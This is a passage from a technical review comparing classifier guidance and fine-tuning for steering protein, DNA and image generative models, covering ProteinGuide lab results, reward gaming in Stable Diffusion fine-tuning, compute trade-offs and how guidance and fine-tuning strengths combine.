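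Liang and colleagues also report that guidance moved the balls further from the training data by a second measure. Their figures support this for the flow-matching models they tested but not for the diffusion models, where guidance scored slightly better than the base model. MPGD was also at a disadvantage because they left out its usual final step, a projection that pulls guided samples back towards realistic ones.

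In these tests, guidance enforced the rule about as well as fine-tuning did, and fine-tuning mainly made the outputs more realistic. This suggests trying guidance first and adding fine-tuning if the outputs follow the rule but look unrealistic.

### From simulation to the laboratory

*ProteinGuide* (Xiong, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) extends discrete guidance to more kinds of protein model, including several that many laboratories already use. Xiong, Gaur and colleagues compared it with supervised fine-tuning and with filtering the base model's outputs. They gave every method the same running time and usually required 100 sequences from each.

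The first task was to improve the stability of eight small proteins, with hundreds of thousands of measurements for training. Guidance had the highest success rate on all eight. Fine-tuning improved on the base model for only some of the proteins, and the team could not fully explain why.

The next task was harder because it required sequences better than any in the training data. The team removed about 100 of the best sequences from the data for each of three proteins, then trained a classifier on 2,000 of the rest. Guidance produced some sequences with higher predicted fitness than any in the full dataset. The fine-tuned model produced less varied sequences, and their fitness values mostly stayed within the range of its training set.

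Guidance outperformed the other methods most where two goals conflicted. The protein PbrR can serve as a sensor for lead in water, but changes that make it bind lead more strongly usually make it bind zinc too. Using 1,098 measured variants, the team looked for sequences that would bind lead much better and zinc less. With guidance, 75 percent of the sequences reached the target region, compared with 16 percent of the best 100 filtered from 1,000 unguided sequences. The fine-tuned model's sequences stayed close to the best variants in its training data.

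These comparisons cover only supervised fine-tuning, which learns from good examples and ignores the rest. A classifier also learns from bad examples. DPO and DRAKES can use that information too, so they would have been stronger baselines. The scores again came from predictors trained on larger datasets.

In the laboratory experiment, Xiong and colleagues tried to improve an adenine base editor, a protein that changes single letters of DNA. They generated 2,000 variants with two unguided models and measured their activity in bacteria instead of relying on predicted scores. They then trained a classifier on the results and used it to guide the models in generating 2,000 more variants. The average log enrichment, which compares how common a variant is with and without selection for editing activity, rose from −0.28 for the unguided variants to 0.66 for the guided ones.

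The most active new variant scored between two known editors, ABE7.10 and ABE8. Other researchers had developed these through seven and eight rounds of directed evolution, in which a laboratory mutates a protein, keeps the best variants and repeats. The model that generated the new variant had no engineered editors in its training data, so it could not have copied one. The experiment shows that guidance can produce real improvements from 2,000 labels, but it did not include a fine-tuned model for comparison, so the case for guidance over fine-tuning still depends on the simulations.

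### What can go wrong in fine-tuning

Like guidance, fine-tuning optimizes for high reward, so it is also prone to proxy gaming. For example, when Wang and colleagues removed the KL penalty in the DRAKES experiments, every protein sequence passed the stability test, but only 34 percent still folded into the right shape, so the share that did both was no better than the base model's. With the penalty, 86 percent passed the stability test, 92 percent folded correctly, and 79 percent did both.

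In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) are less optimistic about the penalty. They used reinforcement learning to fine-tune the image models Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium. One reward was GenEval, an automatic test of whether a picture contains the objects and colours specified in the prompt. When GenEval was the only reward, the models learned to draw the right objects but simplified or omitted the backgrounds, and often repeated the same layout. Rewards based on human preferences led to recurring styles and colours instead.

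A KL penalty slowed this gaming of the reward, but Liang, Zhang and Yang found similar faults in pictures from runs with and without the penalty when reward levels were similar. They conclude that the penalty mainly delays the gaming. They judged the faults by eye and did not measure how bad they were.

In the protein experiments, by contrast, far more proteins folded correctly with the penalty than without it, although the median predicted stability was almost the same (1.10 with the penalty and 1.11 without). This is probably because the penalty only discourages outputs that are improbable under the base model. A protein that doesn't fit its backbone is improbable under a model trained on matching pairs, but a picture with a plain background is ordinary, so a model can exploit that shortcut without moving far from the base model.

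A more direct remedy is to add rewards that cover what the first one misses. When Liang, Zhang and Yang combined GenEval with a human-preference score, the backgrounds became richer. But in a test with three rewards, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.50 on GenEval, compared with 0.64 when GenEval was the only reward. Gaming still appeared after enough training, so the researchers recommend stopping early.

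Guidance can also produce samples that score well without having the intended qualities, as the search for high-scoring images in MIRA showed. In the DNA task above, classifier guidance raised predicted activity from 0.17 to 3.30, while the share of sequences judged accessible fell to zero. But a user who notices this problem in a guided model can lower $s$ and generate again within minutes, whereas correcting a fine-tuned model requires an earlier saved version or a new training run.

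Training can also fail outright, though such failures are easy to notice. Liang, Zhang and Yang compared three reinforcement-learning algorithms on Stable Diffusion 3.5, and one did not converge when the reward was GenEval or the accuracy of written text.

Side effects on behaviour that the training did not target are harder to detect. The missing backgrounds are one example, since nobody had rewarded plain pictures as such. In another, the PbrR experiment, Xiong and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model gave sequences in the target region lower probabilities than the base model did. Training on the best known variants had therefore made the wanted ones harder to find. They warn that forgetting can also affect general knowledge, such as what makes a protein stable.

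Guidance can't cause forgetting, and turning it off restores the base model exactly. LoRA, the method Xiong and colleagues used in the PbrR test, can also be turned off to restore the base model, but it doesn't prevent side effects while it is on. Anyone who fine-tunes a model should therefore also test it on tasks the training was not meant to change.

### Labels, samples and changing rules

When only a few hundred labels are available, guidance has an advantage over supervised fine-tuning because its classifier can learn from all of them. Fine-tuning on only the top 5 percent of 200 labelled sequences, for example, leaves ten training examples.

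This argument is weaker against fine-tuning with a reward model, which learns from the same labels as a classifier would. With few labels, the reward model is inaccurate, and both methods perform worse. Fine-tuning becomes safer as the number of labels grows, and Yang and colleagues expect that reinforcement learning may do better than guidance with many more than a few hundred labels. No study described here has varied the number of labels while keeping the base model and task the same, so the number at which fine-tuning overtakes guidance is unknown.

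Whether guidance or fine-tuning takes less computation depends largely on the number of outputs. Liang, Zhang and Yang generated 3,840 images in each of 300 training rounds to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5, or about 1.15 million images in total. If a guidance classifier added 25 percent to the computation for each image, roughly what the relative sizes of Dhariwal and Nichol's networks imply, guidance could steer about 4.6 million images before its extra computation equalled that of generating the training images. If guidance doubled the computation, as classifier-free guidance does, the two would be equal after about 1.15 million images. The true break-even points are probably later, because fine-tuning also requires updating the weights, which takes more computation than training a small classifier.

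Efficient forms of fine-tuning would lower these numbers, as would guidance that needs more compute. A method that evaluates a large reward model 20 times per step can use far more compute than the base model.

With fine-tuning, this count restarts every time the rule changes. In the PbrR experiment, Xiong and colleagues also chose three different balances between lead and zinc binding and generated 50 sequences for each. They only had to change the guidance thresholds, without retraining the base model or the classifiers. On average, 85 percent of the sequences fell in the requested region. A fine-tuned model would have needed a new dataset and a new training run for each balance. Guidance would still have needed a new classifier for a completely new rule.

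### Using both

Some of the guided systems above also included fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a general protein model on natural relatives of the target protein, then used guidance to steer it towards higher fitness. It was one of the two best diffusion models in their study. This division makes sense because the protein family stays the same throughout a project, while the fitness data change with every round.

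Fine-tuning can also help when the base model almost never produces the desired output, because guidance then has to push the sampler into regions where both the base model and the classifier are unreliable. For these cases, Xiong and colleagues suggest first retraining the model towards the target and then guiding it.

Reinforcement learning can supply the guidance network. Liang, Zhang and Yang train a critic to work out which denoising steps contributed to a good image. The critic is a copy of the diffusion model that predicts the final reward from a noisy image, the same job a noise-aware classifier does. After fine-tuning, they keep the critic and follow its gradient during sampling.

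One experiment compared guidance with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ images and keeps the one with the highest human-preference score. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, one guided image scored higher than the best of several unguided images from the fine-tuned model. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, guidance improved on the fine-tuned model but scored below best-of-$n$. Combining the two methods gave the highest scores for both models. The same score was used as the training reward and for evaluation, so some of the gain may come from exploiting flaws in the score rather than from producing images people prefer.

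The formula for the shared target explains why this risk increases when both methods use the same reward. Fine-tuning ideally produces $p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\alpha}$, and guidance at strength $s$ multiplies that by $e^{s\,r(x)}$:

$$p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\alpha}\,e^{s\,r(x)} = p(x)\,e^{(1/\alpha + s)\,r(x)}$$

The strengths of fine-tuning and guidance add up. A model fine-tuned with $\alpha = 0.25$ and then guided at $s = 2$ has a total strength of $1/0.25 + 2 = 6$, even though $s = 2$ may look cautious. Anyone who adds guidance to a fine-tuned model should start with a low guidance strength, or use guidance for a condition that the fine-tuning did not cover.
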